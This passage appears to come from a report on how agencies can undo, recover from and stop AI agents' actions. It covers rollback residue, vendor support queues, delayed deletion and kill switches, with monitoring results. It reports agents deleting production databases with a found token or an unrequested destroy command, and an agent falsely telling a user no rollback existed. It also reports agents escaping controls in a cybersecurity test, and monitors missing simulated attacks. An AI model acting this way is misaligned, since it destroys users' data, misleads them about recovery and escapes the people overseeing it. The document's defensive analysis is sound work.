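The evidence on budget changes is less clear. Google's three reasons don't include them, but its reference page for programmers, *BiddingStrategySystemStatus*, lists a status for a strategy that is "learning because of a recent budget change". Neither page gives a threshold, so the 20% figure looks like a rule of thumb. Google Ads coach Jyll Saskin Gales argues that modest budget changes won't break a campaign's performance.

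"Restart" is also too strong a word, because Google's bidding algorithms keep learning after the status disappears, and data from earlier campaigns can speed up calibration. A Google product manager quoted by PPC Land says the status means that the system is calibrating, not that the campaign is missing its targets.

Even so, undoing a change of bid strategy means changing the strategy a second time. If the firm's ads bring in five bookings a day, 50 conversions take ten days. Although the old setting would return in seconds, performance might not recover until the following week. The account manager would also struggle to tell whether the rollback had worked. For Search Ads 360, Google's *About bid strategy learning in Search Ads 360* recommends waiting two or three conversion delay cycles before judging the effect of a significant change.

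### The residue of an overspent budget

Suppose the firm's ad campaign has an average daily budget of £100 and has spent £1,000 in the first ten days of June. Just after midnight on 11 June, the agent adds a zero to the daily budget, making it £1,000. By 9 a.m. the campaign has spent £640, when it would normally have spent £40. The account manager presses undo, and within seconds the budget is £100 again.

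residue = £640 − £40 = £600

The rollback fully succeeded, but the firm has still spent £600 on the extra ads. If those ads brought in bookings that earned it £150, its net loss is £450.

Google's spending limits don't recover the money either. Google's *How budget changes take effect* explains that most campaigns can spend up to twice the highest average daily budget set that day, even if it has since been lowered. The limit for 11 June therefore stays at £2,000, and the campaign could in theory spend another £1,360 before midnight. It will probably spend much less, because Google takes the lower budget into account when it serves further ads. Pausing the campaign for the rest of the day would be safer.

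The monthly limit simply moves up. At £100 a day it was £3,040, because Google multiplies the daily budget by 30.4. When the budget changes, Google recalculates the limit as the amount already spent plus the new daily budget for each remaining day, including the current one:

£1,640 + (20 × £100) = £3,640

The new limit is £600 higher than the old one, so Google's rules don't require the campaign to make up for the overspending later in the month.

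### Is any change fully reversible?

On a strict definition, almost no change is fully reversible. Waghmare and Sufi's third condition rules out exact restoration once an outsider has seen the change, so a new page title stops being fully reversible when the page gets its first visitor.

Full reversibility might be rare. With AI help, two researchers drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they labelled 31 as restorable and 115 as irreversible. One of the researchers then reviewed 150 of the tools, including all 31 labelled restorable. He agreed with that label for only one and rated the other 30 as harder to undo.

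He mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so this isn't independent evidence. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. An agency that labels its own agent's actions should write down those assumptions next to each label.

If only fully reversible changes could go live without approval, an agent could do little alone except read and write drafts. But reversibility comes in degrees. A clumsy page title that three people see at 1 a.m. is a much smaller problem than a false public statement that thousands read. Waghmare and Sufi's R2 already allows some difference from the earlier state if the cost has a known limit and the person responsible accepts the result. A more workable standard would allow a change without approval if the effects that remain after a rollback are predictable and small enough to accept.

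An agency can also make a change easier to undo before the agent makes it. Suppose the agency's system holds every email the agent writes until 10 a.m. Until then, each email meets all three conditions for exact restoration, because the account manager can delete it and no customer has seen it. In simulations by Zhai and colleagues, which used a stand-in for the language model, undoing carried no penalty when the user changed their mind before the agent took any compensable or irreversible action.

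The hold on an outgoing message has to last until someone is likely to check it. A 30-minute hold on an email written at 1 a.m. would expire while everyone was asleep. But a hold can also last too long, since a bank-holiday offer is worth little the day after the holiday.

Different changes need different preparation. A saved copy protects a file but can't undo a disclosure, so a delay or a draft is more useful for emails and public statements. None of these measures recovers advertising money already spent, but a budget cap reduces the amount at risk. If the firm had capped the agent's daily budget at £120, the campaign could have spent at most £240 on 11 June, instead of £2,000.

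Drafts and holds can also change who is in control. If an email goes out at 10 a.m. unless someone objects, the agent is still acting on its own, but if the email is not sent until someone releases it, the hold is an approval gate.

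## Why should a rollback not wait on a support queue?

Even a fully reversible change can stay live for days if only the vendor's staff can start the rollback. In February and April 2026, agents deleted two companies' databases. The hosting companies still had copies of both, but one customer waited about a day to get his data back and the other about two. In the Replit incident of July 2025, the customer could restore his database himself, regardless of what the agent told him.

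### DataTalks.Club: a day's wait for a hidden backup

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a "state file", and its destroy command deletes everything on the list.

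On 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to add a new website to the same setup. He had agreed to most of what followed, as he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate, but he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He also let the agent run Terraform itself. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he adds that he had switched off its permission requests.

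Grigorev's state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began building duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, while he copied the old state file across and pointed the agent to it. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one without his noticing. It then said that using the destroy command would be cleaner, and he let it go ahead. He thought the command would remove the duplicates, but it deleted the live platform. An approval gate would have helped only if it had shown him exactly what would be deleted.

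| Time | What happened | Who could restore the data |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February, about 11 p.m. | The agent runs the destroy command. Grigorev finds the site down and the backups missing. | AWS |
| About midnight | He contacts AWS and buys a higher support plan. | AWS |
| About 12:30 a.m. | AWS finds a snapshot that he can't see in his account. | AWS |
| 1 to 2 a.m. | They talk by phone, and the support engineer passes the case to an internal team. | The internal team at AWS |
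| About 10 p.m. | AWS has made the snapshot visible, and Grigorev has rebuilt the database from it. | Grigorev |

All AWS customers can contact customer service, but technical support depends on their plan. Grigorev told Rootly that he couldn't open a technical ticket until he upgraded, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS promised a reply within an hour on the new plan and replied in 40 minutes. The restore then took about another 21 hours, and it isn't clear that the upgrade made it any faster.

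Grigorev could probably have avoided most of the wait with one setting. According to AWS's *Introduction to backups*, AWS keeps automated backups after a database is deleted only if the customer chooses to retain them. Terraform deletes them by default, and GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* proposes changing that default for one of the company's services. With retained backups, Grigorev could have started the restore himself. In the backup routine he has since built, creating a database from a backup takes 20 to 30 minutes.

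### PocketOS: two days' wait for a 30-minute recovery

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how an agent in the coding tool Cursor hit a login problem while working on a test version of the system. The agent found an access token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. This erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

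| Time | What happened | Who could restore the data |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 24 April 2026, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume. | Railway, from copies the customer can't see |
| Within ten minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive and its head of solutions publicly on X. | Railway |
| Saturday 25 April, more than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still can't tell him whether recovery is possible. PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup. | Crane, up to three months ago; Railway, the rest |
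| Sunday 26 April | Crane and the chief executive get in touch, and the data is back 30 minutes later. | Railway |

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the deletion and says the customer is "back up with all their data", but gives no time for either event. Leib (2026) reports the Sunday recovery in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News article in which both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, give the figure of 30 minutes. Leib implies that the deletion happened on Saturday, but Crane's post clearly puts it on Friday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows Crane's announcement of the recovery dated 27 April, perhaps because of time zones.

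Both Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) report a 30-hour outage, which seems to be a misreading. Crane had been waiting 30 hours for an answer when he wrote his post, and by then his customers were already working again with the old data. Neither he nor Railway says how long the service was fully down. The most recent three months of data were missing for about two days.

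Railway had the data all along. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" for all customers, but that the agent's command also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Almost none of this would have happened if he could have restored the database on Friday afternoon. The wait probably also complicated the restore, because the firms had been working with the three-month-old data in the meantime. Someone presumably had to merge two days of new records with the recovered ones, which is the same problem as the 12 edited page titles on a much larger scale.

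### Replit and SaaStr: an undo that the agent said didn't exist

Jason Lemkin, the customer in the Replit incident, founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent falsely answered that the rollback feature didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin reported on 18 July 2025, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback had worked after all. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, and neither account gives a time for it.

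Lemkin's problem was therefore bad information. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described a one-click restore for a project's entire state. SaaStr later listed one-click restore among Replit's improvements, so the button may not have existed in that form when Lemkin needed it. Replit now makes the agent consult the company's documentation, which should improve the agent's answers, but the user still has to trust them. It would be safer to list the available restore points on a page the user can open without asking the agent.

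Such a page can also be wrong. Grigorev's AWS account showed no snapshot, and Crane's Railway dashboard showed no usable backup. In all three incidents the data had survived, but the customer had good reason to think it was gone. A customer should therefore test the list of restore points by restoring one.

Three publicised cases show how recovery can fail, but not how often it does, because people rarely write about an agent's deletion that someone undoes within five minutes.

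### What a queue adds to a rollback

Time in a support queue counts towards exposure time, and a short promised response time doesn't necessarily reduce it much, because support can respond long before service is restored. In May 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account. According to webhosting.today (2026), Google restored access within seven minutes of an emergency ticket, but Railway's services were down for about eight hours in total.

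The wait also depends on what the customer pays. Railway doesn't guarantee a reply on its cheapest plans, according to its *Support* page. Customers on the Pro plan usually get help within 72 hours, and those who spend at least $5,000 a month can get an acknowledgement of an outage within one hour. Buying a better AWS plan in advance would have saved Grigorev perhaps an hour out of 24. He had no business plan when his database disappeared, although AWS recommends Business Support+ as the minimum for live systems.

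Publicity may also affect whether a customer gets data back. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted a live database with the same command, apparently without an agent. A Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Crane, whose post had 6.8 million views by the following Wednesday, got his data back 30 minutes after reaching the chief executive.

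The audience may have made the difference. But the earlier customer marked a duplicate thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, as solved without explaining why, so that data may have come back too. Cooper might also have acted just as quickly on a private message.

Support queues are longest when something has gone wrong for many customers at once. *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (2026) describes a customer whose database wouldn't start after the May outage. The customer received a bulk message, then a promise to investigate, and only after about a week, repair instructions. The first step was to make a backup, which the customer's plan didn't include.

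An agency has to decide whether an agent may act alone before anything has gone wrong, and the biggest problem with a support queue is that the agency can't know in advance whether it will work. The agency can test its own undo button by deleting a dummy database and restoring it, but it can't test whether a support engineer will find a hidden copy of a real one. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says only that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days.

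Asking the vendor beforehand may not settle the matter either. In spring 2026, in *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, a Railway employee told a customer that the company kept no automatic snapshots or backups of volumes. In *Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume*, another customer, who had lost rows from a database, learned that Railway didn't offer data recovery for "user-initiated actions". Yet Abdelwahab says Railway maintains disaster backups whether or not a customer sets any up. Perhaps the company kept them for hardware failures and its support staff didn't count them as an option for customers' own mistakes. Crane wants hosting companies to publish binding recovery times, which would help, though a customer still couldn't rehearse the recovery.

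### Delayed deletion

Railway's main response to the PocketOS incident was to extend delayed deletion to its API, the interface through which other software gives it commands. When a customer deletes a volume in the dashboard, Railway schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails a link that cancels it. Abdelwahab had promoted this feature before the incident. But the agent used the API, where the same deletion took effect immediately. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours as well. If the API had had this delay a week earlier, Crane could probably have cancelled the deletion on Friday afternoon without speaking to anyone.

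Delayed deletion lets a person reverse an otherwise permanent change in one action, but only if it covers the command that made the change. Nobody has to judge whether the agent was right to delete something, and it works even if nobody has set up a backup.

In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway employee specified that the company had changed the API command that deletes a volume. Abdelwahab said more broadly that "all deletes now soft delete for 48 hours." In June, a customer accidentally deleted a live project while clearing out empty ones with Railway's command-line tool. According to *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (2026), Railway's staff replied that deletions through the command line or the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions through the dashboard. Either the new delay didn't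 cover whole projects or the reply was out of date. The customer had to wait for the storage team to check whether anything was left, and the thread closed without an answer.

An agent can also destroy data without deleting the volume that holds it. In *Production Data Loss* (2026), Railway's staff explained that a wiped volume, unlike a deleted one, can't be recovered through the 48-hour window. The window presumably wouldn't help either if an agent deleted every row in a customer table but left the table in place.

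Like a hold on outgoing email, the delay has to last until someone is likely to check. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes, but a firm that didn't check its systems until Monday morning would have been too late. A bank-holiday weekend, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Tuesday, lasts 88 hours.

The undo window should also be longer than the usual wait for support, in case the customer can't find the undo option. Railway's Pro customers usually get help within 72 hours, so a 48-hour window may close a day before help arrives.

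The cancellation link also has to reach someone who will act on it. If an agency's agent deletes something in a client's account, the email probably goes to the client, who may not know what it refers to.

### The case for leaving restores to the vendor

One good argument against rejecting vendor help altogether is that the vendor's staff saved the data in the first two incidents. Without AWS, Grigorev would have permanently lost the records of his older courses. Without Railway, PocketOS would have had only its three-month-old backup and whatever Crane could reconstruct.

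Self-service restore is also dangerous, because restoring a snapshot erases later work. In the wrong hands, a restore button is much like a delete button, and an agent could press it. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse while trying to fix it. The customer with the broken database in May claimed that Railway's own AI agent had attached an empty volume in place of the original during recovery attempts. Staff later found the data still on the original volume, so the agent doesn't seem to have destroyed anything, though the confusion probably didn't help the recovery.

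Some restores need an expert. According to GitLab's internal staff guide, *Deleted Project Restoration*, bringing back a single deleted project requires staff to restore a backup of the full database, extract the project's records and recover its files from a different server. Some data, such as container images, can't be recovered. The repair that Railway suggested in May involved resetting the database's transaction log, which risked losing whatever was in progress at the time of the crash. When the customer tried the suggested command, it failed because it had to run under a different user account. Few agency operators could do this safely, and a single button for it might do more harm than good.

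A self-service undo can also fail when the vendor's own systems go down. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) explain in *Incident Report* that suspending Railway's account took down its dashboard and API, where a customer would normally start a restore.

### Separating the right to restore

These arguments are reasons to take some care over who can restore what, but not to make the customer wait in a queue for an ordinary restore.

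The agent should not be able to start a restore, delete a backup or shorten a deletion delay. Those rights should belong to named people with separate logins. For the tool-rental firm, those people would probably be the account manager and someone at the client, so that one person's holiday doesn't block a recovery.

According to AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*, a person must type "delete me" to delete a retained backup through the website, but a command-line instruction can also delete it. An agent with full access to the account could delete the database and then its backups. Grigorev now exports copies to storage that Terraform doesn't manage, but he keeps them in the same AWS account. He accepts that risk because he works alone, and he no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

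A restore should normally create a new copy and leave the live data alone. The point-in-time recovery in Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* does this by building a second database next to the existing one. A mistaken restore then wastes only some storage and a few minutes, and an expert can inspect the copy before anyone switches over to it. The customer whose database had lost rows wanted an older version in a separate place so they could copy the missing records from it.

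The vendor's own recovery is then a fallback for when the customer's restore fails or the problem needs a specialist. It helps to know in advance how to reach emergency support and what the current plan includes. But an agency shouldn't count on the vendor's recovery when deciding whether an agent may act alone, because the agency can't test it. A copy with another company would help if the vendor itself is down.

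The separation has to exist in practice. Crane had created his token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete volumes. He blames Railway for offering no narrower permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to choose. An agency can check the separation by using the agent's credentials to try to delete a dummy backup. If the deletion succeeds, the agent has too much access.

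## What does a manual kill switch stop, and what does it leave in place?

An agency has to decide who can restore a client's data, and also who can stop the agent and what "stopped" means. An agent is usually several programs working together. At the tool-rental firm, a scheduler starts the nightly task and a process on the agency's server carries it out. The process gets its next step from a language model, which usually runs on another company's computers. It then uses credentials to change the client's website or advertising account, and those systems may pass its instructions on to others. A kill switch interrupts this chain at one point, and anything after that point can keep running.

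### What each kind of stop leaves running

| What the switch does | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses new tasks | Work that has not begun | The current task, which may have 200 titles to go |
| Ends the running process | The agent's next step | Jobs queued in other systems, other copies of the agent, and a scheduler that starts it again |
| Cuts access to the model | Any step that needs a new decision | A script that the agent has already started |
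| Revokes credentials | New logins, and use of the revoked credentials | Tokens that nobody revoked, and credentials that nobody knew the agent had |
| Blocks a restart | New runs on the machines it covers | Copies on other machines, and the current run |
| Cuts network access | Contact between the blocked machine and everything else | Changes to files on that machine, and work that other systems have already accepted |

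Ending the agent's process may not stop work it has already started on another system. Suppose the agent uploads a file of 400 titles to the website's bulk-import tool instead of editing the pages one at a time. The import runs on the website's server, so it will finish even if someone switches off the agency's server halfway through.

Revoking credentials works better, because the website itself then refuses the agent's requests, but it may not take effect at once. Okta, whose software manages logins for companies, describes the kill switch in its product for AI agents as three manual steps. An administrator disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the authorization server, which issues access tokens. The agent can then get no new tokens, but the ones it already holds work until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them too.

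Suppose the tokens last an hour, the agent gets a new one at 8:50 and the account manager finishes the three steps at 9:01. The agent can go on editing until 9:50, which at 50 titles an hour means about 40 more wrong titles. If the tokens lasted five minutes, it could change four more at most. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends short-lived credentials where possible, and this is a good reason to follow that advice. Revoking the token may not stop the edits, since some services check only its signature and expiry time, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid.

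The agent may also hold credentials that the switch doesn't cover. At PocketOS, the agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file, so disabling the agent's own identity would not have revoked the token. The NCSC advises organisations to count all such access as part of an agent's blast radius, including software keys, permissions to act inside other applications and logged-in sessions. An agency could list these next to the instructions for stopping the agent.

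### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

On 3 November 2026 the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike launched an AI Kill Switch in Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring agents inside a company. In its press release, CrowdStrike says a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, keep it from relaunching on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cut off its access to the company's network. An authorised administrator triggers the switch, and an audit trail records each use.

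The version on sale at launch seems to do less. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), it blocks the agent's access to its models at a gateway, a checkpoint between the two. Controls over cloud systems, identities, business applications and browsers are still in development. CrowdStrike also plans to terminate agents on the computers where they run, but has given no date. Its press release acknowledges this limit, saying the switch stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". CrowdStrike's blog post (2026) describes the feature more modestly, as control over model access and a foundation for wider containment.

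Cutting off the model will probably stop most agents within one step, because without it they can't decide what to do next. But if the agent has written a short program that works through all 400 titles, that program can run to the end without calling the model again. An agent that reaches its model by a route outside the gateway would also keep running. A buyer should ask which of the promised controls work today, and on which machines.

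CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, exaggerated when he told CNBC that companies building agents "never had the off button, and now they do" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*). TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several similar products, including one from Straiker that can suspend a single agent or revoke its access to particular tools. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a switch that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. That range is useful because operators may hesitate to use a switch if it can only shut everything down.

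Whichever layer it acts on, the switch must lie outside the agent's reach.

### A payment agent stopped halfway

Suppose the tool-rental firm asks an agent to refund 100 deposits of £50. For each refund, the agent looks up the booking, sends an instruction to the payment provider, records the refund in the booking system and emails the customer. It misreads the amount as £500. The firm's bookkeeper notices and presses a switch that immediately ends the agent's process.

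| State of the refund | Number | Overpayment | What the switch does | What someone still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | 30 | £13,500 | Prevents it | Correct the amount before restarting |
| Scheduled with the provider for 10 a.m. | 9 | £4,050 | Nothing | Cancel it before 10 a.m. |
| Sent, but no reply yet | 1 | £450 | Nothing | Ask the provider what happened |
| Paid | 60 | £27,000 | Nothing | Ask the customer to return the difference |

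The switch saves the firm £13,500. Saving another £4,050 depends on whether the bookkeeper knows about the nine scheduled refunds, and the agent's screen may show only that it has stopped. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. Customers already have the £27,000. Asking for it back is a compensating action, and some customers will probably refuse or not reply.

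The one refund without a reply could be paid twice. The process ended after sending the instruction but before recording the result, so the booking system shows no refund. If someone restarts the agent, it may send the refund again. The usual protection is to give each refund a unique reference and have the provider reject a second instruction with the same reference. Without that, the bookkeeper has to check the provider's records before anyone restarts the agent.

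A system is in a safe state when people can leave it alone without further harm. Here, that means no new refund can start, no incorrect payment is scheduled for 10 a.m., and the bookkeeper has a list of the 61 refunds that need following up. Ending the process achieves only the first of these. A better switch would block new payments, cancel scheduled ones and save a list of everything unresolved. Separate software should do this, since the agent itself may be malfunctioning.

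TechTarget distinguishes a hard stop from a session quarantine. A hard stop immediately ends the agent's connections and processes and revokes its keys. A quarantine suspends a problematic task or queue without crashing the agent, so people can correct the fault and resume. The refund agent needs a quarantine, provided the quarantine also holds the payments at the provider. If an attacker had taken control of the agent, a hard stop would be better, even though it would leave more to clear up.

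Turning an agent off can also leave things worse than letting it finish. Suppose the agent raises the firm's advertising budget from £100 to £300 a day for a bank-holiday Monday and plans to lower it at midnight. At noon the account manager stops the agent because of a bad page title. The budget stays at £300 until someone notices, which could cost about £200 extra a day. If the agent had scheduled the return to £100 in the advertising platform when it raised the budget, the platform would still have lowered it. So queued jobs aren't always a problem, but the account manager needs to know what they are.

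She also needs to know who can approve a restart. Gulf News suggests settling this before an incident, because technical staff know how to disconnect an agent while business staff know what the interruption could affect. For the refunds, the bookkeeper seems a better choice than the person who manages the server.

### Manual and automatic triggers

PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so a manual switch could not have helped. TechTarget says kill switches should take effect within fractions of a second and regards a manual button as a last resort, for faults that automatic responses miss. The vendors' rule, by contrast, requires a manual stop.

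The simplest automatic trigger is a circuit breaker, which halts the agent when it passes a fixed limit, such as one on spending or requests per minute. Other triggers rely on a judgement about behaviour. TechRadar describes a product from Trust3 AI that can stop an agent when its security score falls below a threshold or when a person presses the button. Okta's switch has no automatic trigger, even for policy violations or abnormal behaviour. Okta advises customers who want a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the manual steps. It lists automatic triggers as a planned feature.

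A circuit breaker would work well for page titles because it could stop the agent after 20 changes, even if nobody had noticed the missing word "rental". But it helps only when harm builds up over many actions. At PocketOS a single command did the damage, so an automatic switch that reacted to the deletion would have come too late. Protection against that kind of harm has to come before the action or delay its effect.

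Triggers based on behaviour also raise false alarms. Suppose an agency's agents make 10,000 changes a month, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 109 alarms, 100 of them false. The agency can probably handle three or four alarms a day if each one pauses a single task until a person looks at it, but if each one stops every agent in the agency, somebody will soon turn the monitor off. So it makes sense to let software trigger small stops and leave the large ones to people.

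### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI overhauled its response system after July 2026, when its agents escaped their controls during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An AI monitor now reads the reasoning that OpenAI's models write out as they work, and pages researchers and security engineers if it finds signs of danger. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that these responders pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and it told two members of the US Congress on 2 September that its engineers were building automated shutdown.

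Thirty minutes is 200 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. Gulf News notes that the 30 minutes start when the monitor pages someone, so the real delay may be longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If that is a separate half hour, as it seems to be, an agent could misbehave for an hour before anyone has to pause it.

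For slower incidents, an hour may be quick enough. Axios reports OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, so it doesn't tell us much about how well the monitoring would work on the next one.

The best feature of OpenAI's rule is that doubt leads to a pause, whereas an agent with an ordinary manual switch keeps running until a person decides to stop it. An agency could also have software stop the agent if nobody answers an alert. Suppose the tool-rental agent starts at 1 a.m. and writes 50 titles an hour, and an alert goes out at the 20th title, at 1:24, while the account manager is asleep. If the agent kept running, she would find 400 wrong titles at 9 a.m. If software stopped it after 30 minutes without an answer, it would halt at 1:54, after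 writing 45 titles.

Waiting half an hour before stopping the agent makes sense only if an unnecessary pause would do a lot of harm. Work on page titles can wait until morning, so the agency might as well stop the agent immediately.

Monitoring on this scale takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, although an OpenAI spokesperson said the company wouldn't pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI offers a related service to customers who build agents on its models. The service can stop a conversation automatically, according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, but it reviews the agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent acts without waiting for the review. What the service can stop depends on how the customer's software sends requests and preserves the conversation. OpenAI warns that it can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and tells customers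 to keep human approval for consequential actions.

### Knowing which agent to stop

Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, who compared CrowdStrike's switch to a brake, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than identifying the right one in time and proving afterwards what it did.

Some of Anthropic's results support him. Axios reports that the company tested its automated monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitor caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Anthropic's headline figure of 50% of malicious behaviour caught therefore seems to include every attack the monitor spotted at least once. If each attack went through all ten trials, the average chance of catching one on a single attempt was between 23% and 47%. The figures come from a report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and newer monitors may do better. Ordinary mistakes may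 also be easier to spot than deliberate sabotage, but they could be harder, because an agent that makes page titles worse by mistake gives no sign of bad intent.

CrowdStrike's other announcements suggest it recognises that a manual kill switch helps only once someone has noticed a problem. At the same conference, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced software to recognise abnormal agent behaviour even when no rule is broken. It also announced a plan to buy Fiddler, whose technology is supposed to let companies see what each agent did and why. The kill switch got most of the publicity, but these tools may matter more to a customer who doesn't yet know anything is wrong.

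Identifying the right agent to stop depends partly on whether each agent has its own identity. If three agents share one login to a client's website, the change log shows the same author for all of them. The account manager must then guess which to stop, or stop all three and interrupt two that were working properly. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and, according to CIR Magazine, wants organisations to be able to attribute actions to a particular system or user. With separate identities, the account manager can find the agent in the log and revoke its credentials without affecting the others.

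### Steering an agent before stopping it

Check Point, another security company, argues that a kill switch should be the last resort, according to the Finnish technology publication ETN. Its argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of trouble. Sometimes an outsider hijacks an agent, for example by feeding it malicious instructions. Check Point thinks software should then stop the agent immediately, because no person can react fast enough. Much more often, in its view, the agent goes too far in trying to finish its task. When it meets an obstacle, it uses a tool it shouldn't, deletes files or fetches data from a source it has no permission to use.

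Stopping an over-eager agent also stops its useful work, which may leave a customer's request unanswered or a software migration half done. Check Point warns that people will look for ways around a safeguard that interrupts them too often. It proposes "agentic steering" instead, in which software compares each action the agent plans with its assigned task, allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to offer the agent a safe alternative.

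In Check Point's own experiments, steering agents toward an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no safeguard. ETN gives no figures and notes that the experiments were done in a research setting and did not measure a commercial product. The experiments also seem to test the less relevant case, since Check Point recommends steering mainly for over-eager agents and an immediate stop for attacks.

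The argument is still good for some faults. If an agent tries to delete a client's old images to free up space, telling it to archive them instead lets the work continue without losing the images. But steering depends on recognising a dangerous action before it happens. An agent asked to shorten page titles would seem to be doing what it was told when it dropped "rental", so the software would probably allow the change. Steering could reduce how often someone needs the switch, but they would still need one.

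### Trading firms and high-risk AI in EU law

The law that most directly addresses the refund problem covers algorithmic trading. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, as an emergency measure, at every trading venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order.

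This goes further than stopping the algorithm, because it also covers instructions that have already left the firm. An equivalent button for the tool-rental firm would cancel the nine scheduled refunds and prevent the 30 that haven't started. It would not recover the 60 the provider has already paid. Article 12 doesn't reverse completed trades either, and Knight Capital's losses came from those.

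The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of systems. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (the company that develops it or has it developed) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

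Article 14 resembles the vendors' rule in having one control for reversing and another for stopping, but its requirements for those controls are weaker. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and it doesn't require a reversal to take one action or to work without the provider's help. Its examples of output include recommendations and decisions, so reversing an output may only mean overruling a decision, such as the rejection of a job applicant, without undoing everything that followed from it. The Act is stronger on supervision, because Article 14 makes the two controls part of human oversight and doesn't offer them in exchange for less of it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

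These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

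Most marketing work will probably fall outside Article 14, but agencies could easily miss one exception. The list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to place targeted job advertisements, so an agent that runs a client's recruitment campaign might need the controls even though one that sells drill hire does not.

### Duties on developers and controls for users

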